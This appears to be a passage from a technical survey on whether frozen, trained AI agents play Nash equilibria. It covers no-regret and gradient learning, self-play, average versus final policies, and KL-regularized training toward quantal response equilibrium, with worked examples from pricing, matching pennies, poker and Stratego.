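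Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle to learning Nash equilibria in ordinary games is computation. They conjecture that if players could quickly compute each step of some rule that converges in every game, then computers could also find Nash equilibria quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that computers can do this. They proved versions of the conjecture for two families of rules, but the general case remains open.

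Approximate equilibrium is not always easier to reach. Milionis and colleagues extended their theorem to approximate equilibria and to a set of games with positive volume, so the result survives small changes in payoffs. This version requires a stronger assumption, that the rule leaves every approximate equilibrium in place.

A similar barrier affects gradient methods. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies points where, to a first approximation, no player can gain by slightly changing strategy. Gradient methods commonly aim for such points when a full equilibrium is too hard to find. In one zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs, where each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1, these points form a loop and one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic method for this game can remain at every such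 point once there and also keep the full set stable and converge to it from every start. The result does not cover randomized methods or methods that settle on one selected point.

### Random search and what it costs

Randomness offers a way around these theorems. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) describes a rule that works in every finite two-player game, even if the players do not know that they have an opponent. A player picks a mixed strategy and keeps it for a "day" of many rounds, but tries a random action in a few rounds chosen at random. If any action earned clearly more in those rounds than the usual strategy earned in the others, the player ends the day by drawing a new mixed strategy from a list, where every strategy has some chance of being drawn. Otherwise the player keeps the old one.

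Away from equilibrium, at least one player usually notices a better action and draws again. Near equilibrium, neither notices a much better action, so both tend to stay. With suitable settings, and after enough time, the players' behaviour on any given day, not just their long-run average, is within ε of equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. They may still move away from equilibrium occasionally, because a run of luck can make a bad action look good.

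Exhaustive search for an approximate equilibrium can take a very long time. If players set their probabilities in steps of 5%, a player with three actions has 231 possible mixed strategies, and two such players have 53,361 pairs to search. With ten actions each, there are about 100 trillion pairs, and testing one pair takes a whole day of rounds. Babichenko and Rubinstein observe in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) that all the known uncoupled rules that reach approximate equilibrium rely on this kind of search.

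Better learning rules cannot eliminate long learning times in general. Hart and Mansour (2010) proved in *How Long to Equilibrium?* that the time uncoupled players need to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. They treated learning as communication in which each player starts out knowing only their own payoffs and can learn about the others' payoffs only from the others' actions.

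The conference version, *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007), proves the result for pure equilibria by dividing the players into two groups. Each group has a private list of combinations of everyone's actions, and the payoffs make a combination an equilibrium only if it is on both lists. To find a pure equilibrium, or show that none exists, the groups must determine whether their lists overlap. In the worst case, this takes at least one bit of communication for every possible combination. Thirty players with two actions each have about a billion combinations and reveal at most 30 bits per round, so they need about 36 million rounds.

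Correlated equilibrium requires far less communication, which grows only as a power of the number of players. Babichenko and Rubinstein showed that the exponential bound for Nash equilibrium holds even if the players use randomness and accept an approximate equilibrium. For two players, their bound is only a small power of the number of actions. These limits therefore matter most in markets with many participants, and hardly at all for two ink shops that each choose between two prices.

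### The argument against frozen agents

All of these results, positive and negative, concern players who keep adjusting. The sceptic's second step begins there:

1. The theorems about learning in games describe players who revise their choices in response to what happens when they play.
2. Nobody revises a deployed agent's frozen weights in response to what happens when it plays.
3. So the theorems do not describe the deployed agent's play.

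The first premise fits how researchers describe learning dynamics. Biggar and colleagues, for instance, say that these dynamics model "the reaction of agents to the experience of repeated play". The second premise follows from the definition of frozen weights.

An ink shop's agent that always posts the high price has a regret of 1,460 after a year. Multiplicative weights has a bound of about 135 on expected regret over the same period, but no such bound applies to a fixed policy.

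Play between two such policies is also stable, but this is not evidence of equilibrium, because two policies that ignore the history of play will repeat any pair of strategies forever, however bad. In Nash's "mass action" story, stability was evidence of equilibrium because people who had found something better would have switched.

Frozen agents can still play an equilibrium, as Condorelli and Furlan's networks nearly did in games they had not seen before. The argument shows only that learning during those games cannot explain such play if the agents' choices, like their weights, stay fixed.

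One of the four main replies to this argument is that the theorems apply to training, and the deployed agent is the result. However, many of the theorems cover only the average of the policies used during training, while developers usually deploy the last one. Another is that frozen weights do not imply frozen choices. The argument's premises switch from "choices" to "weights", but an agent with frozen weights can still respond to the history in its context window. Such an agent may be learning in every sense that matters, subject to limits such as Nachbar's theorem on how well players can learn to predict one another.

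The remaining two replies place the learning outside the agent. One is that people may have learned how to play, and a language model may have picked up the results from their writing. The other is that shops and vendors may drop agents that earn too little, so the mix of agents in use adapts even though no individual agent does. In each case, the defender has to identify a process of adjustment and explain why it would reach equilibrium, since such processes often fail to do so.

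### Expectations that nobody has tested

Learning can also settle in a state that is not a Nash equilibrium when players never test some of their beliefs, like the seller who never dares to raise the price. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines the weaker kind of equilibrium that learning may reach instead. Each player makes a best response to beliefs that are correct about everything the player observes, but may be wrong about how others would react to moves that nobody makes.

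Mistakes of this kind can support outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. An example with the same structure as one of Fudenberg and Levine's adds a manufacturer to the ink market. Each shop earns 1 if neither starts a price war. If either starts one, the manufacturer backs one shop without knowing who started it. The shop it backs earns 3, and the other earns nothing. Each shop is sure that the manufacturer would back the other, so neither starts a war and neither discovers that at least one of them is wrong.

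In a Nash equilibrium, both shops would have to be right about what the manufacturer would do. If the manufacturer would back shop 1 with probability p, then shop 1 gains from a war whenever 3p > 1, and shop 2 gains whenever 3(1 − p) > 1. At least one of these holds for every p, so peace cannot be a Nash equilibrium outcome.

When there are only two players and each holds a single belief about the other, their visible play always matches that of some Nash equilibrium. Their full strategies may still be far from equilibrium, because they include reactions to moves that never occur.

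This matters for an agent whose weights are frozen after training. Updates depend on the situations that came up in training. If no simulated rival started a price war, training never tested the agent's response to one, and whatever response the weights produce is a side effect of training on other situations. This can happen even if the agent has no beliefs in any human sense. If the agent responds badly to a price war after deployment, it will repeat the mistake, whereas an agent that was still learning could correct it. Testing trained agents against unfamiliar opponents can expose such responses.

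### What multi-agent learning is for

The force of the sceptic's argument depends on what someone wants from a theory of learning. In *If Multi-Agent Learning Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2007), Shoham, Powers and Grenager complained that researchers had been pursuing different aims without separating them. They distinguished five:

- computing the solution of a game;
- describing how people and other natural learners behave;
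- finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another;
- designing agents that learn to cooperate towards a shared goal;
- designing agents that earn as much as possible for themselves among other agents.

İşeri and Bayraktar (2026), in *The Learning Approach to Games*, summarize the complaint that equilibrium is used without justification, both as a goal for learning and as a standard for judging it. In their own example, a player who enters a rock-paper-scissors tournament against ten opponents and always plays the equilibrium strategy cannot be exploited, but is also very unlikely to win.

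Several researchers replied in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In *Perspectives on Multiagent Learning*, Sandholm largely accepted the classification but noted that direct algorithms often solve games faster than learning does. He also thought designers should increasingly treat the choice of a learning rule as a strategic decision. In *No Regrets about No-Regret*, Chang answered the criticism that no-regret rules do badly against opponents who react to them, arguing that simple modifications can help. In *Multiagent Learning Is Not the Answer. It Is the Question*, Stone objected that game theory can usefully frame only part of the subject.

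The numbered argument threatens the second of the five aims most directly, because an economist who predicts prices is describing behaviour. It does not affect the first. A developer who uses self-play to compute a strategy can freeze the result, just as anyone can write down the answer to a calculation, and Brown introduced fictitious play as a way to compute strategies. A developer with the last aim needs to know how much the agent will earn against the opponents it will actually meet, and an equilibrium strategy is not guaranteed to earn the most against them.

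### Dynamics as the prediction

Because learning does not always lead to Nash equilibrium, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) take the more radical step of keeping the learning and giving up the equilibrium as the prediction. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, they start with a game and a learning rule and ask where the rule leads. Their answer is the set of chain recurrent points, which are points that play could return to with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Resting points and cycles both qualify. A theorem by Charles Conley guarantees that play always approaches this set, so the prediction, unlike Nash equilibrium, always holds.

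However, the prediction that play approaches the chain recurrent set can be very vague. Under the replicator dynamics, an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In matching pennies, play under these dynamics circles the equilibrium forever, and every pair of mixed strategies is chain recurrent, so the prediction rules out nothing.

Biggar and colleagues propose a more informative version, defining the "meaning" of a game as how the replicator dynamics turn a probability distribution over starting points into one over where play ends up. In the driving game, if all starting points are equally likely, half lead to both drivers keeping left and half to both keeping right. The Nash definition lists both outcomes but gives no probabilities.

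This approach also requires behaviour that changes over time. If two deployed agents have fixed policies that ignore the history of play, every pair of policies is a resting point, and play stays where it started. Predicting their behaviour then means predicting which policies developers will deploy, which depends on how they train the agents.

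## The view that training is the learning process

One reply to the sceptic is that the agent learned in training, against opponents that were also learning, and that its frozen weights store the result. Some well-known systems were trained this way. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) write that self-play methods for computing Nash equilibria led to superhuman agents for Go and poker. They write that developers now also apply self-play to language models, by treating training on human preferences as a two-player zero-sum game.

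If an agent is trained by gradient descent and deployed with frozen weights, the view that training is the learning process can justify equilibrium only if the theorems about learning in games cover the training method and their guarantees hold for the saved policy.

### Gradient ascent as a no-regret rule

A theorem that Zinkevich published in 2003 links training to regret. *Gradient Descent without a Gradient* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) summarizes it. In each round, a player chooses a point x(t) from a bounded convex set, such as the set of mixed strategies, and then learns that round's payoff function u_t. The payoff must be concave in x, meaning that a straight line touching its graph at any point never passes below it. The player then takes a step of size η along the gradient g(t), and if the step leads outside the set, moves to the nearest point inside.

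Let x* be the best fixed choice in hindsight, D the largest distance between two points in the set, and G the largest possible gradient. Each step changes the squared distance to x* by at most

−2η g(t)·(x* − x(t)) + η²G².

Because the payoff is concave, g(t)·(x* − x(t)) is at least as large as u_t(x*) − u_t(x(t)), the round's contribution to regret. A round with high regret therefore moves the player closer to x*, which can't continue for long because the player started at most D away. Adding up T rounds gives

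regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

which equals DG√T when η = D/(G√T). In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a player who adjusts the probability of heads has D = G = 1. Regret over 10,000 rounds is then at most 100, compared with 59 for multiplicative weights.

A player needs to know the whole payoff function to calculate the gradient, but in reinforcement learning a grader scores only what the agent did. Flaxman and colleagues showed that a player can still estimate a gradient from one payoff per round, but their bound on expected regret grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T.

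### Two players climbing at once

The regret bound doesn't describe the players' path. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, worked out that path for two players with two actions each. If α and β are the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 use their first action, player 1's gradient is βu − c and player 2's is αu′ − c′, where u, c, u′ and c′ depend only on the payoffs.

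In the ink shops' one-day game, u and u′ are zero and both gradients are always −4, so the probability of a high price falls steadily to zero. In the driving game, u and u′ are both 2, and almost every starting point leads to both drivers keeping left or both keeping right. In matching pennies, u is 4 and u′ is −4, and the players circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it.

Singh and colleagues proved that in every two-player, two-action game, the players' average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, provided that the gradient steps are infinitely small or shrink at a suitable rate. If the strategies themselves converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies the strategies circle the equilibrium without converging, but each player's gains and losses cancel out over a full circle.

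When a developer stops training in matching pennies, the strategies saved are one point on that circle. If the circle has a radius of 0.4 and training stops when both players show heads with probability 0.78, the frozen player 1 wins 0.32 per round on average, whereas the equilibrium payoff is zero. Player 2 could win 0.57 per round by always showing tails, and would have moved in that direction if training had continued.

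### Policy gradients

Neural networks don't usually adjust probabilities directly. The network gives each action a a score y(a), called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(y(a)). The standard method in reinforcement learning, policy gradient, changes the scores in the direction that raises the expected payoff. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared it with multiplicative weights in the simplest case, where there is only one situation and the player sees what every action would have earned:

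- multiplicative weights: y(a) rises by η [u(a) − ū]
- policy gradient: y(a) rises by η π(a) [u(a) − ū]

Here π(a) is the action's current probability and ū is the policy's average payoff. With very small steps, multiplicative weights becomes the replicator dynamics. Policy gradient differs only by the factor π(a), but this makes it slow to raise the probability of an action that has become rare. If an action has a probability of 1%, its score changes a hundredth as fast as it would under multiplicative weights.

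Hennes and colleagues tested multiplicative weights and policy gradient in matching pennies against an opponent who showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Multiplicative weights had nearly the same total regret however long the game was. Policy gradient's total regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even when the researchers tuned its step size for each game length. When they added a third action that forfeited the round, policy gradient's total regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average regret did not go to zero. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, even policy gradient's average policy did not reach the equilibrium.

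They fixed this by dropping the factor π(a), a one-line change to the training code. According to *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for learning in games, the new update reduces to multiplicative weights, and its guarantees hold when a table stores a separate policy for each situation. The regret theorems therefore cover some training methods but not the most common one.

### The final policy and the average policy

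Even a method with low regret may end in the wrong place. Consider a game in which player 1 chooses a number x to make xy small, and player 2 chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. With gradient steps of size 0.1,

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.1 y(t) and y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.1 x(t).

Squaring and adding shows that x² + y² grows by exactly 1% per step, so the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √1.01. Players starting at distance 1 are at distance 1.64 after 100 steps. By then they have circled the equilibrium about one and a half times, and their average position is only 0.26 away from it. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, attribute this cycling to player 2 having to relearn a good response every time player 1's choice changes sign.

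Averaging helps here only for a while. After 1,000 steps, the players are about 145 away from equilibrium and their average is 1.4 away. The regret theorem excludes this case because it requires a bounded set and a step size suited to the length of training.

The final policy can also be poor in bounded games. Cai and colleagues note that for a large class of no-regret rules, including multiplicative weights, the final policy fails to converge even in two-player zero-sum games. When the players update on sampled actions, multiplicative weights ends up near the boundary of the strategy space in every non-trivial game of this kind, according to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021). If a developer trained two agents this way to play matching pennies and stopped late, at least one of the saved agents would probably show the same side of the coin nearly every time.

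### Deploying an average or a population

The simplest remedy is to deploy the average policy. Cai and colleagues want convergence at every step, so they describe running any no-regret rule for T − 1 steps and outputting the average at step T as a trivial workaround. A developer about to freeze an agent needs only the last output, so the workaround is good enough if the developer can compute the average policy.

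Averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't generally average their policies, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights. Developers have to average the behaviour instead. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind many poker programs, does this with a table. It places a separate no-regret learner at each information state, a set of situations that the player can't tell apart, such as those that differ only in the opponent's hand. Each learner values an action by the payoff it would lead to, weighted by the probability that chance and the other players would bring the game to that point. Low regret at every information state implies low regret in the whole game, so in two-player zero-sum games the average policy approaches a Nash equilibrium.

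The average must weight each policy by how often it reached a situation. Suppose one past policy reached a betting decision in 90% of games and always bet, while another reached it in 10% and never bet. The policy that plays like an even mixture of the two bets there with probability 0.9, not 0.5.

Many games have too many situations to list in a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play, in which each agent has two networks. One uses reinforcement learning to approximate a best response to the opponents' past behaviour. The other learns to imitate the agent's past best responses, so it stores the average policy. In training, each agent mostly plays its average policy but follows its best response in 10% of games. Those games produce the examples that the second network imitates.

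In Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck, the average policies reached an exploitability of 0.06, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. The second network needs a memory that samples evenly from all of training, and when Heinrich and Silver replaced this memory with a window of recent games, their method diverged too.

Another option is to keep the old policies and mix them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, called their version policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It starts with one random policy per player and repeats the following steps:

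1. Simulate games between all the policies found so far and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a meta-strategy, which gives each policy in a player's population a probability.
3. For each player, train a new network to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from the others' meta-strategies, and add it to the population.

The opponents' policies stay fixed while the new network trains, so step 3 is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If the meta-strategy is always a Nash equilibrium of the table and the new networks are exact best responses, the process reaches an equilibrium in two-player games, though it may have to find every strategy first, as in rock-paper-scissors. The deployed agent is a set of frozen networks, and it plays the equilibrium only if it makes a new draw from the set for each game.

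### Making the final policy converge

Developers can also change the update so that the final policy itself approaches equilibrium. An optimistic update extrapolates the gradient's latest change by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. An extragradient update takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original position. In the game xy with steps of 0.1, both updates bring players who start at distance 1 from equilibrium to about 0.61 after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 1,000. A penalty for deviating from a reference policy can also stop the cycling, though it changes the equilibrium that training finds.

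These methods work beyond two-player zero-sum games. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) studied harmonic games, which are games of conflicting interests where, at every combination of actions, the suitably weighted gains and losses from all possible single-player switches sum to zero. Under a mild condition on the game, a family of optimistic rules converges to a Nash equilibrium, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. When payoffs in these games are sums over pairs of players, the same rules without optimism move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate.

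The constant factor depends on the game and may be very close to 1. Cai and colleagues point to a proof that optimistic multiplicative weights can be arbitrarily slow in some zero-sum games. They avoid this by having each player play the running average of the strategies produced by an underlying rule. In two-player games the payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so each player can work out from consecutive payoffs the payoffs the underlying rule would have received. In zero-sum games, the gap to equilibrium then shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

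That result assumes that players see what every action would have earned. When players see only the payoff of the action they took, Cai and colleagues obtained a slower rate of about 1/T^(1/5). *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) shows that the rate improves to about 1/√T if players also see their opponents' actions. Ignoring constants, the gap after 10,000 rounds would be 0.16 at the slower rate and 0.01 at the faster one. Simulated training can usually supply the opponents' actions, so the faster rate is more relevant to self-play.

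### Correlation lost at deployment

Outside zero-sum games, deploying the average creates a different problem. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (D) or chicken out (C).

| Chicken | Player 2: D | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: D | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Player 1: C | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Suppose that during training the players spent half the rounds at (D, C) and half at (C, D), so each earned 4.5 on average. This record is a correlated equilibrium. If a player is told to dare, the other will chicken out, so switching would lower the player's payoff from 7 to 6. If a player is told to chicken out, the other will dare, so switching would lower the player's payoff from 2 to 0.

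The developer now freezes each player's average policy, which plays D half the time. The two agents draw their actions independently, so all four outcomes are equally likely and each agent earns 3.75 on average. They are no longer in equilibrium of any kind, because an agent whose opponent plays D half the time earns an average of 4 by playing C and 3.5 by playing D.

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, call these separate averages marginal strategies. They point out that agents who meet after deployment may lack the shared history that kept play coordinated during training. Deployed agents who can see each other's earlier moves might coordinate again, for example by taking turns to dare, but that coordination would come from their behaviour during play.

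Freezing the final policies instead could preserve (D, C), which is a Nash equilibrium. This is safe only if both agents come from the same training run. If player 1 comes from a run that ended at (D, C) and player 2 from one that ended at (C, D), both dare and earn nothing.

### Payoffs as a function of the weights

Zinkevich's theorem also requires payoffs to be concave in whatever the player adjusts. A player's expected payoff is linear, and therefore concave, in the probabilities of a mixed strategy, but training adjusts a network's weights. Even a policy with a single weight can violate the requirement. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 shows heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)), where w is the weight. Against an opponent who favours heads, player 1's payoff is an S-shaped curve in w, which is not concave because it bends upwards on the left.

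Without concavity, there may be no equilibrium in the weights. Daskalakis gives a zero-sum example in *How to train deep neural nets to be strategic*. Each player picks a number between −1 and 1. Player 1 wants to maximize the squared distance between the numbers, and player 2 wants to minimize it. If the numbers differ, player 2 wants to move closer, and if they match, player 1 wants to move away. So no pair of numbers is an equilibrium, or even a local equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing their number slightly.

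Gradient learning can still come to rest in this game. If player 1 starts at 0.1 and player 2 at 0, equal gradient steps move both to the right at the same speed until player 1 reaches the upper limit of 1. Player 2 then catches up, both gradients become zero, and training stops. This is not an equilibrium, because player 1 earns 0 and could earn 4 by jumping to −1. Someone who saw only that the weights had stopped changing could easily mistake it for one.

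According to Daskalakis, points where no player can gain, to a first approximation, always exist when the set of allowed choices is bounded, closed and convex. But in the worst case, any method that relies on payoffs and their gradients needs exponentially many evaluations to find even an approximate one, including in two-player zero-sum games. By contrast, gradient descent finds local minima efficiently when a single network is trained on a fixed task.

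Researchers have designed updates to find better points. Martin and Sandholm describe local symplectic surgery, an update by Mazumdar and colleagues for finding genuine local equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. Its exact form solves a system of linear equations at every step, which takes too much computation for large networks, so its designers proposed an approximation. Martin and Sandholm's own method trains additional networks to find best responses and adjusts the players to reduce how much those responses would gain.

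Players can also randomize over weights. Daskalakis reports that gradient descent efficiently finds a local version of coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a finite list of joint weight settings over which each player's average gradient is close to zero. The list is a joint distribution over all players' weights, so a developer who deploys each player's networks separately loses the correlation between their weights, as in the game of Chicken.

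Poker programs that use counterfactual regret minimisation avoid this difficulty because they adjust probabilities in a table. In *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, Daskalakis notes that games with several moves become concave when rewritten in suitable variables, which makes no-regret methods usable. Replacing the table with a neural network removes that guarantee, although the results in Leduc poker show that training may still get close to equilibrium.

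### What the saved policies keep

The reply works best for two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent. Two developers can therefore train agents in separate runs, save the average policies, and still get a pair close to equilibrium. They don't need to preserve any correlation between the policies, because each player's average is enough on its own.

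Part of this also holds with three or more players if the game is nearly a sum of two-player games with constant total payoffs. MacQueen and Wright proved that if every payoff in an n-player game is within δ of the corresponding payoff in such a game, the marginal strategies of any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium to within 2(n + 1)δ. They tested this in three-player Leduc poker with a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. Among the strategies that training found, payoffs were within 0.009 of such a game on average. The saved strategies always formed a Nash equilibrium to within 0.013, compared with 0.130 in an earlier study. Unlike in two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy in these games doesn't guarantee its player a particular payoff against other opponents.

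In general-sum games, the safest case is training that settles on a pure equilibrium. The final and average policies then agree in the long run, and there is no correlation between the agents' actions that could be lost. If the game has several pure equilibria, as Chicken does, agents from different training runs may still clash because they learned different ones.

The two ink-pricing agents would avoid that clash in the one-day game, because the low price is best whatever the rival does and separate training runs should all arrive at it. If the agents are instead trained on the game repeated over many days, and future profits count for enough, it is an equilibrium for both always to post the low price, and another for both to post the high price until one of them undercuts. One vendor's training may have settled on the first and the other's on the second, in which case the pair is not in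 equilibrium even though each agent's policy is part of one.

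## Training with entropy or KL penalties and quantal response equilibrium

A penalty that pulls each policy towards a fixed reference policy can stop gradient training from circling an equilibrium. With this penalty, the final policy provably converges in two-player zero-sum games, so this is the best-supported form of the view that training is the learning process. The limit is a quantal response equilibrium, which may be some distance from a Nash equilibrium.

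### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. Their players respond to each other's actual behaviour but make mistakes. In the account that Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) give in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, random noise disturbs the payoffs. If each player picks the action that looks best and the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the player chooses action a with probability proportional to

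exp(Q(a)/α),

where Q(a) is the action's expected payoff against the others' strategies and α is the size of the noise. This is the logit version of the equilibrium. Expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Players choose almost at random when α is large and almost always choose a best response when it is small.

The same formula describes players who make no mistakes but pay a penalty for departing from a reference policy ρ. Such a player chooses the policy π that maximizes

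Σ π(a) Q(a) − α KL(π, ρ), where KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/ρ(a)].

At the best π, the player can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, so Q(a) − α ln[π(a)/ρ(a)] must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

π(a) proportional to ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/α).

If ρ gives each of n actions the same probability, the KL divergence equals ln n minus the entropy of π, a measure of how evenly π spreads its probability. Penalizing the divergence then amounts to rewarding entropy, and the formula becomes the logit formula. A logit quantal response equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each player's payoff also includes α times the entropy of their own strategy. Cen and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games this equilibrium is unique whenever α is above zero.

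The choice of reference can matter as much as the payoffs. Suppose one of two actions has a payoff 1 higher than the other and α is 0.5. The penalized response multiplies the reference odds of the better action by e², or about 7.4. With a uniform reference, the player chooses the better action with probability 0.88. If the reference gives that action a probability of only 0.1, the player chooses it with probability 0.45 and so chooses the worse action more often.

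### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a training rule that finds these equilibria. They called it magnetic mirror descent, and the reference policy is the magnet. In every round, each player does the following:

1. Work out what each action would earn against the opponent's current policy. Call this Q(a).
2. Multiply the current probability of each action by exp(ηQ(a)), as in multiplicative weights.
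3. Multiply the result by ρ(a) raised to the power αη, which pulls the policy towards the magnet.
4. Raise the result to the power 1/(1 + αη), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The new policy maximizes the expected payoff minus two penalties, α KL(π, ρ) for distance from the magnet ρ and (1/η) KL(π, π_t) for distance from the current policy π_t. If α is zero, the rule is multiplicative weights, which gives the first round as much influence as the latest. If α is positive, step 4 slightly shrinks the influence of old rounds each time, which damps the cycle.

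Sokota and colleagues proved that the final policies converge in two-player zero-sum games if η is at most α/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff. The KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policies then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per step. In matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1 and both α and η set to 0.1, this factor is 1.01. After 1,000 steps, the divergence is less than 1/20,000 of its starting value. Without the penalty, the players' policies would spiral away from the equilibrium.

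The proof depends on the game being zero-sum. In such a game, the payoffs push the players around the equilibrium, and only a small error from taking finite steps pushes them away from it. Even a weak penalty can therefore draw them in if the steps are small enough. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, found a less strict condition for convergence from nearby starting points. For matching pennies, the condition is α(α + 2/η) > 1. When they set η to 1, the policies converged at α = 0.5 but cycled at α = 0.3.

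In games with several moves, the proof by Sokota and colleagues applies to the sequence form, which represents a strategy by the probabilities of whole sequences of moves. Reinforcement learning instead updates the policy separately in each situation. Sokota and colleagues found that this version also converged in four small games, though they had no proof.

Later theorems have narrowed the gap. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that the best policy found during training approaches a penalized equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than one for the final policy. Kalogiannis and Farina proved in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* that a penalized method converges globally when the players take turns updating. For large neural networks,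 whose payoffs are not concave in the weights, the evidence for convergence still comes mainly from experiments.

### The gap that a fixed penalty leaves

After deployment, an agent earns the payoffs of the original game, without the penalty. This makes no difference in ordinary matching pennies, because both players show heads with probability 1/2 at equilibrium, with or without an entropy bonus. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a biased version in which it does matter. Player 1 wins 1 if both coins show heads and 2 if both show tails, so at the Nash equilibrium both players show heads with probability 2/3.

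With an entropy bonus and α = 0.5, player 1 shows heads 53% of the time and player 2 shows heads 69% of the time. If a developer freezes these policies, player 2 could gain 0.12 per round by always showing heads, and player 1 could gain 0.03 by doing the same. Reducing α to 0.1 lowers the combined gain from 0.155 to 0.045. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium, so its exploitability stays above zero however long training lasts.

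A developer can make the gap as small as desired by choosing a small enough α. Cen and colleagues show that the combined gain is at most ε if training gets close enough to the penalized equilibrium and α is ε/4 divided by the sum of the logarithms of the players' numbers of actions. With two actions each and ε at 0.01, α is about 0.0018. But a weak penalty damps the cycle slowly. For matching pennies with this α, the theorem for magnetic mirror descent guarantees only that the divergence halves about every 213,000 steps. Cen and colleagues' methods add an extrapolation step, like the optimistic and extragradient updates, which allows much larger steps, and their guarantee is a halving about every 770 steps.

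### Moving the reference

Another solution is to keep the penalty strong but update the reference. Regularized Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD, solves the penalized game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. In the biased version of matching pennies, with α at 0.5 and a uniform first reference, exact solutions at each stage give:

| Stage | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Combined gain from switching |
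|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 69% | 0.155 |
| 2 | 63% | 73% | 0.103 |
| 3 | 69% | 71% | 0.083 |
| 5 | 68% | 66% | 0.050 |
| 10 | 67% | 67% | below 0.01 |

The process can settle only when the solution equals the reference. The penalty then doesn't shift the players' strategies, so they are also in equilibrium in the original game. According to Kubicek and colleagues, slowly moving the reference and gradually reducing α both lead to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, at least when the learner works with whole strategies or the sequence form.

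DeepNash, the best-known system trained with R-NaD, plays Stratego, a board game in which two players secretly arrange their pieces and try to capture each other's flag. The game has about 10^535 possible states, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). DeepNash combined R-NaD with the modified policy gradient of Hennes and colleagues and reached the top three on Gravon, an online platform for human players. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, said in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that he had never before seen an artificial player come close to beating an experienced human.

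*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a superhuman Stratego agent. Ataraxos simulates one further policy-gradient step at each decision, so its play does not come from the saved policy alone.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using plain policy-gradient self-play (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A moving average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights, even though averaging weights does not in general average policies.

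These victories show that the trained policies are strong, but they don't measure how far the policies are from equilibrium, because a policy can beat every human it plays and still have a weakness none of them found.

### Measuring exploitability in larger games

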